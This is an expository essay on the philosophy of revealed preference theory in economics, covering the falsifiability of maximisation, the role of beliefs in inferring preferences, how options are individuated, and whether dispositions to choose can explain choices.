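A customer's score in the experiment also did not predict her score in the supermarket. That makes it hard to treat the index as a measure of how rational someone is in general, and it complicates the link with wealth among the Dutch participants. The supermarket result may not mean that three-quarters of the shoppers lacked stable preferences over food, because the researchers had to assume that each shopper's tastes stayed the same for two years and that her ranking of meat and vegetables did not depend on what else she bought. They found that season, time of day and discounts all affected how consistent the purchases looked.

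### "Something they maximize"

The economist Boland argued in 1981 that there is no point in criticising the hypothesis that people maximise. In his words, "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, break his argument into steps:

1. Nobody can verify a claim about every member of an infinite class, and nobody can falsify a claim that an infinite class has a member of some kind.
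2. The class of decision makers is infinite, so nobody can verify that all of them maximise something.
3. The class of things that someone might maximise is also infinite, so nobody can falsify the claim that she maximises one of them.
4. So nobody can verify or falsify the hypothesis.

A general hypothesis can survive even when each specific version we test is false. If a metal stays solid at 3,000 degrees, that does not refute "every metal has a melting point", because the metal might melt at 4,000. Similarly, if a manager turns out not to maximise profit, an economist can suggest that she maximises sales, and if that is also false, that she wants a quiet life.

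The third step is mistaken, because a single observation can sometimes rule out every member of an infinite class. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with an invented claim that everyone who grew up outside a clinic breathed in, during their first year, some pollutant that makes people completely bald by 25. There may be infinitely many pollutants, but one 26-year-old who grew up outside a clinic and has a full head of hair would refute the claim.

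A cycle in a consumer's preferences can show that no utility function represents them. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, considers a consumer who ranks a strictly above b, b at least as high as c, and c at least as high as a. Any utility function V that represented these preferences would have to satisfy V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a), which is impossible. We therefore do not need to check utility functions one at a time, whereas to look for a melting point we would have to keep raising the temperature.

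Mongin also discusses a simpler example from Herbert Simon. Suppose someone claims that there is a single number k such that y = kx in every observation. There are infinitely many candidates for k, but if y is 2 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2, none of them fits both observations. If the claim is only that each observation has some k, possibly a different one each time, such that y = kx, no data with non-zero x could refute it. "There is something she maximises" has the same ambiguity. It might mean that one ranking fits all her choices, which the first customer's choices refute, or that for each choice there is some ranking that fits it, which is true of everybody and is about all that an Austrian economist asserts.

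Bruce Caldwell agreed with Boland's conclusion but gave other reasons. He argued that the hypothesis is untestable because it does not specify *what* people maximise. We might as well say that they maximise "glitch", without knowing what glitch is. But as Dasgupta and colleagues reply, we can test the hypothesis without knowing this. If someone ranks all her options by how much glitch they contain, her choices must satisfy the weak axiom, and we can check whether they do.

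Boland answered the logical objections by saying that he had been writing about how economists *use* the hypothesis. When a critic shows that some function violates the axioms, a defender can always assert that another function exists which does not. This fairly describes how someone might argue after a critic has ruled out only profit, or only money. It doesn't help against a cycle, because then there is no other function to assert. The defender has to change something else. She could say that the first customer is indifferent between all bundles, that the customer's tastes have changed since Monday, or that the customer was choosing between something other than plain bread and cheese. Caldwell's second argument was of this kind, since he thought economists could always blame a violation on a change in tastes or information.

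Such replies can reconcile the theory with any purchases, but they leave it, like the Austrian version, with no predictions. The unfalsifiability charge therefore applies to an economist who makes these changes whenever she needs them, but not to one who states before the test which functions she allows, how long tastes must last and what the options are.

Dasgupta and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that nobody can test the maximisation hypothesis by itself, because a violation shows only that either the hypothesis or the observer's account of the options is wrong. They acknowledge that every science has a version of this problem. A chemist whose sample melts at the wrong temperature can blame an impurity, but we do not call chemistry unfalsifiable, because she can then test for one.

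An economist can sometimes run a similar check. If she suspects that the first customer's tastes changed overnight, she can offer Monday's prices again on Wednesday. If the customer goes back to buying (1,2), the economist can keep her explanation only by supposing that the customer's tastes changed back. In an experiment with 22 choices, explaining the violations this way might require tastes to switch several times within one session, which is hard to believe. Repeating the prices doesn't test whether cheese at 2 and cheese at 1 were different options to the customer. For that, the economist needs to know what the customer thought she was choosing between.

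## Can a preference be read from a choice without knowing what the chooser believes?

An economist who watches someone choose can see what he takes, but not what he thinks he is taking or what else he thinks he could have had. Guala gives an example of two diners who make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Vincent prefers Pizza Bella Napoli to Pizza Vesuvio, believes that both are open, and goes to Bella Napoli. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes that it is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli too.

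Philosophers call the objection based on such cases the argument from belief, and Beck traces it to Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman. If preferences were just patterns of choice, knowing someone's choices would be enough to know her preferences. But to know Tony's and Vincent's preferences, we also need to know what each of them believes. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) still maintains that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable".

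Tony's belief is about which options he has, but people can also be wrong about what an option is. In an example of Thoma's that Beck retells, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably mispredict what she does at her next meal.

A behaviourist who identifies preferences with dispositions to choose can reply that Tony and Vincent, though they did the same thing tonight, would sometimes act differently. If Tony believed that Vesuvio was open, he would go there, and Vincent would not. This distinguishes the two men, but only by mentioning a belief. The behaviourist could replace the belief with something visible and say that Tony would go to Vesuvio if its lights were on. But Tony would go only if he took the lights to mean that it was open, and he might think the cleaners were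 in. Any other visible sign would also affect his choice only through what he took it to mean.

The behaviourist could also define a preference as a disposition to choose given certain beliefs. Guala calls this "eminently sensible" but thinks it defeats the purpose, because the behaviourist set out to do without psychological concepts such as belief.

### Two unknowns

An economist who wants to infer people's preferences from their choices needs to know their beliefs, but cannot work out those beliefs from behaviour first, because that requires knowing their preferences. For example, Tony's walk to Bella Napoli is evidence that he thinks Vesuvio is closed only if we already know that he would rather eat at Vesuvio. Guala says that the behaviourist cannot escape this circle.

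Any act is consistent with any preference if there is no limit on the beliefs we may attribute to the chooser. If Tony walks past both restaurants into a shoe shop, we can still say that he wants to eat at Vesuvio, as long as we add that he thinks the shoe shop is Vesuvio.

A single choice doesn't reveal what the chooser wants or believes, but a larger set of choices may reveal both. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He used gambles, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Earlier work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Thoma (2021) notes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that Savage derived them from preferences as well.

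The economist can learn what Tony believes by offering him a choice between a bet that pays $10 if Vesuvio is open and a bet that pays $10 if it is closed. If he takes the bet on "closed", he presumably thinks "closed" is more likely, whatever he thinks of the pizza. By changing the stakes, she can find out how much more likely he thinks it is. If he is indifferent between $30 if Vesuvio is open and $10 if it is closed, and every dollar is worth the same to him, he must think "closed" is three times as likely as "open", so he gives Vesuvio a one-in-four chance of being open. Once she knows this, she can use his choice of restaurant as evidence about his taste in pizza.

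Savage proved that the method works in general. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy his axioms, we can assign probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. So the economist can infer both her beliefs and her preferences from a single set of choices, without knowing either beforehand.

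The result assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the chooser in every state, which the choices cannot confirm. Suppose Tony's brother thinks Vesuvio is as likely to be open as closed. If it is closed, he will have to pay Bella Napoli's higher prices, and a dollar will be worth three times as much to him. He too is indifferent between $30 if it is open and $10 if it is closed. He ranks every bet on the two states as Tony does, because the ranking depends only on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of a dollar in that state. Savage's method attributes the same beliefs to both brothers, so it is wrong about one of them. The economist could avoid the mistake by including Bella Napoli's prices in her description of the outcome, but she would have to know that they matter to him.

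Savage's framework also requires preferences between gambles that nobody could offer. For each outcome, it includes an act that leads to that outcome whatever the state of the world. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, observes that people can rarely choose such acts in practice. One of them would get Tony a dinner at Vesuvio even if Vesuvio is closed. It is hard to say what Tony would do if someone offered him that act, but a behaviourist can define his preference only by what he would do.

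### Does the problem affect every version of the theory?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, doubts that the argument from belief applies to either main version of revealed preference theory. The version that uses only rankings stipulates that people know exactly which goods they will get. Savage's version allows for ignorance. If you are unsure whether the apple on the table is real or wax, it treats taking the apple as a gamble that gives you an apple in some states and a lump of wax in others, and it represents your doubts as probabilities of those states.

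Schwarz is right about the formal theories, and Guala agrees that Samuelson's original results took perfect information for granted. But an economist can't use the ranking version to learn anything about an actual person like Sam unless Sam knows what is on the spoon. Whether Sam knows is a fact about Sam's mind, and the theory assumes that Sam does without providing a way to find out.

Schwarz thinks there is a real problem near this one, and that it affects Savage's version too. Before the economist can apply the theorem, she has to decide which gamble each act is. Her description of your act has to fit every state you consider possible. If you think the apple might be wax, she can't describe your act as "taking an apple", but she could try "taking the thing that looks like an apple". Even that description fails if you think there is a slight chance that your arms have just become paralysed,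 because in that state you can't take the thing at all.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) says that a description of someone's options should contain no information she is unsure of, but should be detailed enough to distinguish all the acts available to her. He finds that these two requirements often conflict. Savage's approach therefore avoids the circularity between belief and preference only after someone has described the options, and a good description depends on how things look to the chooser.

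### The last apple

Even when nobody is mistaken, it can be hard to decide how finely to describe the options. Sen gave the best-known example in 1993. A dinner guest finds one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, he would have taken one. He therefore takes an apple from the larger menu but refuses it from the smaller one, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

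*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) describes a case in which polite choices form a cycle. Your host lets you choose between two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. Dietrich and List make the same point about someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake, and object that the classical theory cannot distinguish him from someone who is simply inconsistent.

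The natural response is that the economist has described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, since only the first leaves the bowl empty. If the economist counts them as different options, the guest no longer violates the axiom. The same change accounts for the woman's choice of coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings.

Economists often avoid the issue by assuming that people care only about the bundle of goods they end up with. Schwarz objects that people care about other things too, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what they value. Still, the assumption has the advantage of giving the economist a fixed list of options before she looks at any choices.

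### How to remove any cycle

Without a fixed list, redescription can make any choices consistent. Take someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ordering fits these choices. Now count "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as separate options, and do the same for B and C. The three options become six:

| Menu | What she takes | What she leaves |
|---|---|---|
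| A and B | A when the alternative is B | B when the alternative is A |
| B and C | B when the alternative is C | C when the alternative is B |
| C and A | C when the alternative is A | A when the alternative is C |

Each of the six options appears on only one menu, so her choice from one menu cannot conflict with her choice from another. Of the 720 possible rankings of the six options, 90 fit her choices. Filipović shows that splitting only A is enough to remove the conflict. "A when the alternative is B" then ranks above B, B above C, and C above "A when the alternative is C".

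The economist can relabel the options this way whatever the chooser picks, so no choice could refute the claim that she has an ordering. With three options, there are eight ways to choose from the three pairs, and two of them are cycles that would refute the claim. Labeling each option with the pair it came from turns the three options into six, and then none of the eight would refute it. For larger menus, the economist can label each option with the whole menu. If someone takes soup at noon and salad from the same menu five minutes later, the economist can add the time to the label.

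With labels like these, we also can't predict any choices. Schwarz imagines that you really prefer taking an apple, when offered an apple and a banana on a Monday afternoon in Paris, to taking a banana in those circumstances. He says that when options are described this finely, the same option never comes up twice, so we can't infer anything about one choice from another.

Afriat's theorem answered the unfalsifiability charge for a fixed list of goods, but the charge applies again if the economist may redescribe the options after seeing the choices. Fumagalli (2020), in *On the Individuation of Choice Options*, reports that prominent decision theorists fear that such redescription will make their theory trivial or unfalsifiable.

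The philosopher John Broome raised a similar problem about rationality in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (first published in 1993). A Humean, in his sense, thinks no single preference is irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference are irrational, such as cycles. Broome pointed out that if people may divide up their options as they like, nobody ever has a cyclical pattern, and the moderate view permits everything the extreme one does. He was asking what reason requires of us rather than how to test a theory of behaviour, but both the moderate Humean and the economist need some limit on how options may be redescribed.

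### Limits based on reasons and preferences

Broome's limit is that we should count two outcomes as separate exactly when some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. If cowardice is a good reason to avoid an outcome, staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering are different outcomes, and Maurice is consistent.

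Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate the thought of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Broome's limit is supposed to allow Maurice's preferences but rule out Herb's.

It is not always clear how to apply this rule. In a variant that Filipović discusses, Maurice knows that if he stays home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to go and see some. Is feeling silly a good enough reason to count two outcomes? If it is, Filipović asks why Herb's hatred isn't. To answer, we would already need to know which preferences are rational.

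Broome's limit also excludes features that help economists predict choices. Suppose a superstitious shopper refuses anything that costs exactly $13. An economist who records the price as part of the option can forecast what the shopper will buy. If the superstition does not justify a preference, Broome's limit rules out recording the price this way, and the shopper's choices look inconsistent. Behaviourists have another reason to reject the limit, because it makes someone's preferences depend on what would be reasonable as well as on what she would choose.

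James Dreier proposed in 1996 that we accept Maurice's description of his options but ask him about choices he could never face. If he ranks "home when the alternative is Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, he ought to rank "home when the alternative is Rome" above mountaineering. He can never choose between those two, because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative to home is no longer Rome. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and say whether he would like that better than the mountains. If he says no, his preferences are cyclical after all.

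This makes consistency a real requirement again, but Mamou and Filipović both doubt it is the right one. Mamou invents Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for another reason. She loves skiing more than staying at home and Rome more than skiing, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She fails the test that Maurice passes, since she would rather ski than stay at home whatever the alternative, yet her preferences still seem reasonable. Mamou allows that Dreier could reply by testing all such comparisons, but this would make the standard much more demanding. Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test, since he might well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and his investments would still form a cycle.

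A behaviourist cannot use Dreier's test, whatever its merits as a standard of rationality. The six options in the table above make fifteen pairs, but the chooser could face only three of them. In each of the other twelve, at least one option would come with the wrong alternative. A preference between the options in such a pair cannot be a disposition to choose between them, because the chooser could never face that choice. Dreier restores the content of the theory by relying on preferences that the chooser could reveal only in imagination.

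According to Beck, Fumagalli lets us include a factor in the description of an option only if we can show that the agent's preferences track it. For this to help against the unfalsifiability charge, we need evidence beyond the inconsistency we are trying to remove. To test whether Sen's guest refuses the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, the host could announce that there are more in the kitchen. If the guest still refuses it, politeness was probably not his reason.

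Mamou argues that decision theory should not set a limit of its own. Savage required that a description of the states leave out no relevant aspect, and Mamou takes this to mean that it should include whatever matters to the agent. On his view, decision theory applies only once we have such a description, and we need a separate theory of which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that this gives Herb everything he needs, because it matters a great deal to Herb whether the alternative to Fiat is Volkswagen.

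### Describing options by beliefs alone

These proposals refer to good reasons, to what someone prefers or to what matters to her. If an economist has to know such things before she can say what the options are, she cannot define preferences as dispositions to choose between them. Thoma therefore tries to describe options by using only the chooser's beliefs, an approach she calls "limited mentalism". Beck quotes two conditions from her, which come to this:

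- **Consistency with belief.** The description of the options should be consistent with what the agent believes about her possible actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other.
- **Features that make a difference.** The description should include a feature of the situation, as the agent perceives it, whenever there are situations in which she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

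The requirement of consistency with belief covers the wasabi and restaurant cases. Sam chose what she took to be avocado, so her choice does not reveal a liking for wasabi. Tony thought Vesuvio was closed, so he was not choosing between the two restaurants, and his choice does not reveal how he ranks them. The requirement about features covers Sen's guest, who would choose differently if he believed the apple was not the last one.

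Hausman complains that on this account Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony believed he couldn't go there. An observer can't see this difference in their behavior. Thoma can accept that, because she does not defend revealed preference theory as a way of avoiding everything unobservable. She favors it because it lets economists leave open what motivates people, which varies a great deal and which psychologists still dispute. A theory can refer to what Tony believes and still take no view on why he likes Vesuvio.

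Schwarz finds the requirement of consistency with belief unclear. Suppose you know that one of two cups contains water and the other petrol, but you mistake one for the other and take the petrol. Describing your options as a cup of water and a cup of petrol is consistent with your beliefs, but nobody should infer from your choice that you prefer petrol. Thoma could answer by applying her condition to each act separately. You believed that the cup you took contained water, so the economist should describe taking it as taking water.

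Partial belief is harder for the economist to deal with. If you merely suspect that an apple is wax, neither "an apple" nor "a wax apple" describes the option as you see it. Your choice will depend on how strong your suspicion is and how much you would mind being wrong. The economist then has to describe the option as a gamble that includes your probabilities, and to get these from your choices she needs Savage's method and its assumptions.

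Thoma's conditions also do not stop an economist from removing cycles, because they require some features to be included in an option's description but exclude none. The person who takes A when the alternative is B leaves it when the alternative is C, so the alternative is a perceived feature that affects her choice. On a literal reading, the condition about features therefore requires each option's label to include the alternative, and these are exactly the labels that made consistency empty. It would require them even for the lunch customer who takes salad over pie and soup over salad, though those choices already fit an ordering.

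A natural repair is to allow only features that can recur on other menus. "When the alternative is B" applies only to menus that contain B, while "leaves nothing for anyone else" applies to the last apple, the last slice of cake and the last seat on a train. An economist who explains the guest's refusal in this second way has to expect similar behaviour in all those cases, and she could be wrong. Dietrich and List develop a theory along these lines, in which people choose between options based on the options' properties. Since properties can combine in new ways, the theory can predict choices in contexts that nobody has observed.

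Herb could still describe his aversion in terms of a recurring property, such as being Italian when something German is on offer. Then we can at least check whether he also refuses Italian wine when there is German wine. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, recommends choosing how finely to describe the options with the sole aim of capturing people's choices in the context of interest. This answers the unfalsifiability charge if the economist fixes the description before making her forecast and counts a failed forecast against it.

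### Do motives come back in?

Beck objects that Thoma's condition about features relies on motives under another name. If someone chooses differently when she believes that a certain feature is present, the obvious explanation is that the feature matters to her, meaning that her preferences track it. Thoma's condition then picks out the same features as Fumagalli's, and an economist would need the same information to apply either. Beck concludes that the two conditions differ only in wording, and that Thoma has not shown how to describe options without appealing to what motivates people.

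This argument moves too quickly from what explains a difference in behaviour to what an economist needs to know. A shopkeeper can discover that umbrellas sell when people expect rain, and stock up when the forecast is bad, without any view about why people dislike getting wet. Similarly, an economist can find out that the guest takes an apple when he thinks there are more in the kitchen and refuses when he thinks there aren't. She then knows which feature makes a difference to his choice, and Thoma's condition does not require her to know whether he acts from kindness, habit or fear of gossip.

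Beck is right that the two proposals may pick out the same features, but this doesn't favour either side. A behaviourist will say that for someone's preferences to track a feature is simply for that feature to make a difference to what she would choose. On that view, Fumagalli's condition restates Thoma's rather than the reverse. Beck's argument counts against Thoma only if a preference is more than a disposition to choose, which is the point in dispute.

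Belief is a more serious problem for Thoma than motive. To apply her conditions, an economist has to know what the guest believes about the apples in the kitchen. She can ask him, but his answer is good evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. She can put the apples in plain view, but that works only if he is looking. These assumptions are usually safe, but they are about what he wants and notices, and she cannot infer all of them from his choices without making more assumptions of the same kind.

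So a behaviourist about preference has to say that a preference is a disposition to choose between options *as the chooser believes them to be*. This is still a claim about what people would do, and it does not make preference a further state behind the choices. But it means that preference can't be defined without mentioning mental states. It is also then hard to maintain that economists should use only choices as evidence. If Tony says on his way out that Vesuvio is closed on Mondays, an economist who ignores the remark will misinterpret his choice of where to eat.

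## Can a disposition to choose explain a choice?

If a preference is a disposition to choose, does it ever explain a choice? The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference theory, thinks that it doesn't. Vredenburgh quotes a passage from his *Rational Decisions* (2009) about a woman called Pandora, who chooses b over a. Binmore thinks that anyone who says she chooses b because it has more utility for her commits the "Causal Utility Fallacy". He also denies that she chooses b because she prefers it. Economists say that she prefers b, and assign it a higher utility, because she chooses it.

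So Binmore accepts the conclusion of the self-explanation charge but doesn't see it as an objection. He thinks the theory is for forecasting, and people can forecast without explaining. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. But other things being equal, a theory that also explains is better than one that only forecasts. Economists do want explanations, and as Beck points out, they often cite preferences as causes of people's choices.

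Binmore may also have conceded too much. The self-explanation charge holds only if preferring the soup and choosing it are the same fact. They are the same if a preference is a single choice, but not if it is a disposition, because a person can have the disposition without making the choice, or make the choice without having the disposition. A customer can be disposed to choose soup over pie for years without anyone offering her the two together, and someone can take soup on a whim without being disposed to choose it.

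A related objection remains, which Vredenburgh calls the causal explanation objection. It is that if preferences are dispositions to choose, they can't causally explain choices, because such dispositions can't. She observes that people on both sides of the debate often find this too obvious to argue for.

### Dispositions in other sciences

In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep. Guala agrees that this doesn't explain why opium has that effect. But the power can help explain why a particular guest fell asleep at dinner. If someone put opium in his wine, the drug's power to make people sleep is part of a good explanation, because it means he could have fallen asleep without being tired or bored.

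Guala says that citing a disposition leaves out the mechanism that connects the circumstances to the behaviour. We can know that a vase is fragile, and handle it with care, without knowing how cracks spread through china. This is an advantage when the mechanism varies. Guala imagines that Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times: once from a gut feeling, once after thinking about the illness, and once from habit. Tony's disposition to refuse pepperoni pizza covers all three refusals, though each had a different mental cause. Guala leaves it to psychologists to explain why people have their preferences, while economists use those preferences to explain behaviour.

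"She took the soup because she is disposed to choose soup over salad" is informative because it implies that she didn't pick at random and that she would probably have taken the soup from a slightly different menu. But it doesn't identify what she likes about soup.

Biologists have faced a similar complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of natural selection have long objected that "survival of the fittest" is an empty tautology if fitness just means a high rate of reproduction. Mills and Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, replied that fitness is a propensity, roughly an organism's tendency to leave offspring in its environment, not the number it actually leaves. Suppose a falling branch kills one of two identical moths and the other has fifty offspring. On this view, the moths were equally fit even though the survivor left more offspring.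 Fitness is therefore distinct from reproductive success, and a difference in fitness can help explain a difference in success.

Even on this reading, it is close to a truism that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring, as it is that people tend to choose what they are disposed to choose. More specific claims are informative, such as that dark moths are fitter than pale ones on sooty trees. Biologists can also explain that the dark moths are fitter because birds find them harder to see. A behaviourist about preference leaves it to others to explain why people are disposed to choose as they do.

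Psychologists had the same argument about learning. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an animal tends to repeat what it did just before something satisfying happened. Thorndike defined a satisfying state without mentioning pleasure, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to bring about. The psychologist Leo Postman warned that a critic could then reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

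Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied by imagining a Martian who watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. A right turn twists the rat's body to the right and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo on the other side of the campus. It also leads the rat to a knotty wooden box, where it finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

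If a "reinforcer" is just whatever followed a response that became more frequent, all six of these are reinforcers. The law of effect then can't fail, because something always follows a response. But by changing them one at a time, the Martian finds that the first five make no difference and that the rat never comes to favour the right without the seeds. He also finds that the effect of the seeds depends on how long ago the rat last ate.

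On Meehl's account, the law has content because a reinforcer found in one setting must work in others. If sunflower seeds teach rats to turn right in a maze, they should also teach rats to press a lever, and the Martian could discover that they don't. If they do, he can explain why a new rat learned to press the lever by pointing out that seeds followed each press and that seeds are reinforcers. He knows from the maze that seeds are reinforcers, so he isn't using the lever presses to explain themselves.

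An economist can do the same with menus. If she infers a customer's ranking of dishes from the choices made Monday to Thursday, and uses it to explain why the customer chose soup on Friday, her evidence doesn't include Friday's choice. Her reasoning is therefore not circular, though it doesn't settle whether the disposition causes Friday's choice or is only a sign that something does.

### Explaining by unifying

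Vredenburgh (2020) answers both explanatory objections by recommending unificationism, a view that Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed in the 1970s and 1980s. According to unificationists, we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns. Newton's theory explains a lot because the same few laws cover falling apples, the tides and the orbits of the planets.

A preference ordering unifies choices in this sense. With ten dishes, the number of ways to pick one dish from each of the 1,013 menus has 690 digits, but only 3,628,800 of these ways fit a ranking of the dishes. An economist who knows the customer's ranking can derive all 1,013 choices from it, so one short fact replaces a long list of separate ones. If explaining choices means unifying them in this way, a preference can explain a choice whether or not it causes that choice.

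However, a summary can also unify choices without explaining them. We can derive that a customer had soup on Monday from the fact that she had soup every day that week, but this doesn't explain why she had it on Monday. Thirty years of daily soup would explain Monday's choice no better, so it doesn't help a unificationist to reply that the week's pattern covers too little.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about laws of nature. David Lewis thought that the laws belong to whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with information. His critics object that a summary can't explain the events it summarises, and his defenders answer that scientists explain events by fitting them into such patterns. The strength of the unificationist reply depends on whether a summary can explain what it summarises, which is still unsettled.

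The reply also makes it hard to distinguish the man who always takes the option he wants least from someone who enjoys what he takes. The same ranking can unify the choices of both equally well. It shows how the first man's lunches fit together, but not that he hates the food.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

Vredenburgh answers the causal objection more directly in her 2023 paper. She assumes that causal explanations describe dependence, so a cause explains an effect if the effect would have been different had the cause been different. She then uses the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing as a case in which an outcome depends on people's dispositions to choose.

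In the model, two groups, which Vredenburgh calls dogs and cats, live on a grid with at most one animal per cell. Each animal has a tolerance threshold F between 0 and 1. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 stays where it is if at least 40 percent of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves. Having the threshold is nothing more than following this rule. If three of the dog's eight neighbours are dogs (37.5 percent), it moves, and if four are, it stays.

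In each round, every dissatisfied animal moves to the nearest empty cell where it would be satisfied. One move can cause others. When a dog leaves, its former dog neighbours have one fewer dog beside them, and some may fall below their thresholds. The cats beside its new cell have a smaller share of cats around them, and some of them may leave.

Vredenburgh describes the best-known case, in which the groups are about equal in size and all the animals have the same threshold, F. The animals end up in a random pattern if F is below one third, and dogs and cats end up in separate neighbourhoods if it is above one third. A small difference in the threshold can therefore determine whether the population segregates, even when no animal requires most of its neighbours to be of its own kind. For example, a dog with two dogs among its six neighbours stays put if its threshold is 0.3 but moves if it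 is 0.35.

The thresholds explain the segregation in Vredenburgh's sense, because lower thresholds would have prevented it. The explanation is also fairly robust, since it holds regardless of how new neighbours came to live next door or why the animals follow the rule. Some might dislike the other group, while others might want a mixed neighbourhood as long as they aren't too heavily outnumbered.

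One might object that nobody could change everyone's threshold without changing anything else about them. An education programme, for instance, might make some residents more tolerant and others less. Vredenburgh, following the philosopher James Woodward, replies that such a change only needs to be logically possible. The moon's position helps to explain the tides even though nobody can move the moon.

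The model leaves out house prices, incomes and discrimination by institutions, so it explains real segregation only where people's own moves are the main cause. But a toy model is enough to answer the claim that dispositions to choose can never explain anything causally. The model also avoids the self-explanation charge, because none of the animals chooses a segregated city, and the city's pattern is not part of the definition of a 0.35 threshold.

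The model is less helpful if we ask why one dog moved. We can say that too few of its neighbours were dogs, and that it follows a rule of moving in such cases. The neighbours are a cause of the move, but the rule adds only that the dog reacts to neighbours in this way. Vredenburgh accepts that revealed preference theorists may have to give up good causal explanations of single choices. We often know someone's reasons for a choice, and those reasons can also explain what she does when she faces options that are new to her.

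A tolerance threshold is also not a preference ordering. For Vredenburgh, any simple rule that leads someone to choose the same option in the same type of context is a "dispositional preference", even if it doesn't rank all the options without cycles. This lets her draw on more kinds of model, but a defence of Schelling's moving rule doesn't automatically extend to the utility functions that most economists use.

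### When motives matter less

Vredenburgh gives three conditions under which a disposition can explain *better* than a psychological state does.

- **Different states of mind produce the same disposition.** Animals that differ in their motives may all follow the same moving rule, and the city segregates either way. If we explained the segregation by hostility, we would wrongly imply that it wouldn't have happened without hostility.
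- **The disposition lies on the border between the agent and the environment.** Some models of financial markets assume very simple traders who respond to prices. The prices carry so much of the information that it is hard to say which part of the behaviour comes from the traders and which from the market.
- **The environment leaves little room for choice.** Vredenburgh borrows an example from Herbert Simon, who describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated, but mainly because the beach is, as the ant has to go around pebbles and up the easier slopes.

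The case of differing motives is the strongest. An economist who knows that people with many different motives all buy less petrol when its price rises can explain a fall in sales without finding out each driver's motive. But we need some reason to think the disposition would survive a change in motives. Vredenburgh finds one in social structure. Competition forces firms to pursue profit whatever their managers feel, and a stable ideology may keep people moving house in the same way even as their attitudes change.

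Simon's ant is less useful to a behaviourist. The shape of the beach explains the ant's detours only because the ant is going home. Vredenburgh acknowledges this when she says that the environment can explain the behaviour *given* the agent's goals. But we were asking whether preferences are anything more than patterns of behaviour, and the same question arises for goals, so the example can't help to answer it.

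### Preference as shorthand

Clarke's position in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* is closer to Binmore's. He thinks that when economists say someone prefers one thing to another, this is shorthand for a claim about what she would choose. His technical term for this is "T-preference". Eve weakly T-prefers lobster to steak if, in some circumstance, she would choose lobster when steak is also on the menu. ("Weakly" means that she might be indifferent.) An economist who uses a model in which Eve prefers lobster need only believe that she T-prefers it. Similarly, a physicist can use the equation for a ball on a frictionless slope while believing only that the friction is too small to matter.

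Clarke imagines researchers who repeatedly offer people a choice between two bundles of Coke and Pepsi. They find that each person takes the bundle with the higher value of a·ln(x) + (1 − a)·ln(y), where x and y are the numbers of cans of Coke and Pepsi, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. For Conor, a is 2/3, and for Rose it is 1/4. Offered either four cans of each drink or nine Cokes and one Pepsi, Rose takes the first bundle and Conor takes the second.

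A psychologist might object that people rarely choose what they desire most. Clarke thinks this is no criticism of the researchers' model, because the model describes choices, not desires. He still allows that evidence other than choices could support the model. For example, if people's skin reacted to a sip of Coke in a way that predicted their value of a in the model, the researchers could use skin measurements to test it.

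Clarke believes that a main aim of economics is to describe how prices, incomes and taxes affect what people choose. Suppose Conor and Rose each have $24 to spend on the two drinks, and the price of a Coke rises from $1 to $2. According to the formula, Conor buys 8 Cokes instead of 16, and Rose buys 3 instead of 6. The higher price explains why they buy less, and their values of a describe how their purchases depend on the price. This explanation doesn't use their choices to explain themselves, because nobody has claimed that a caused anything.

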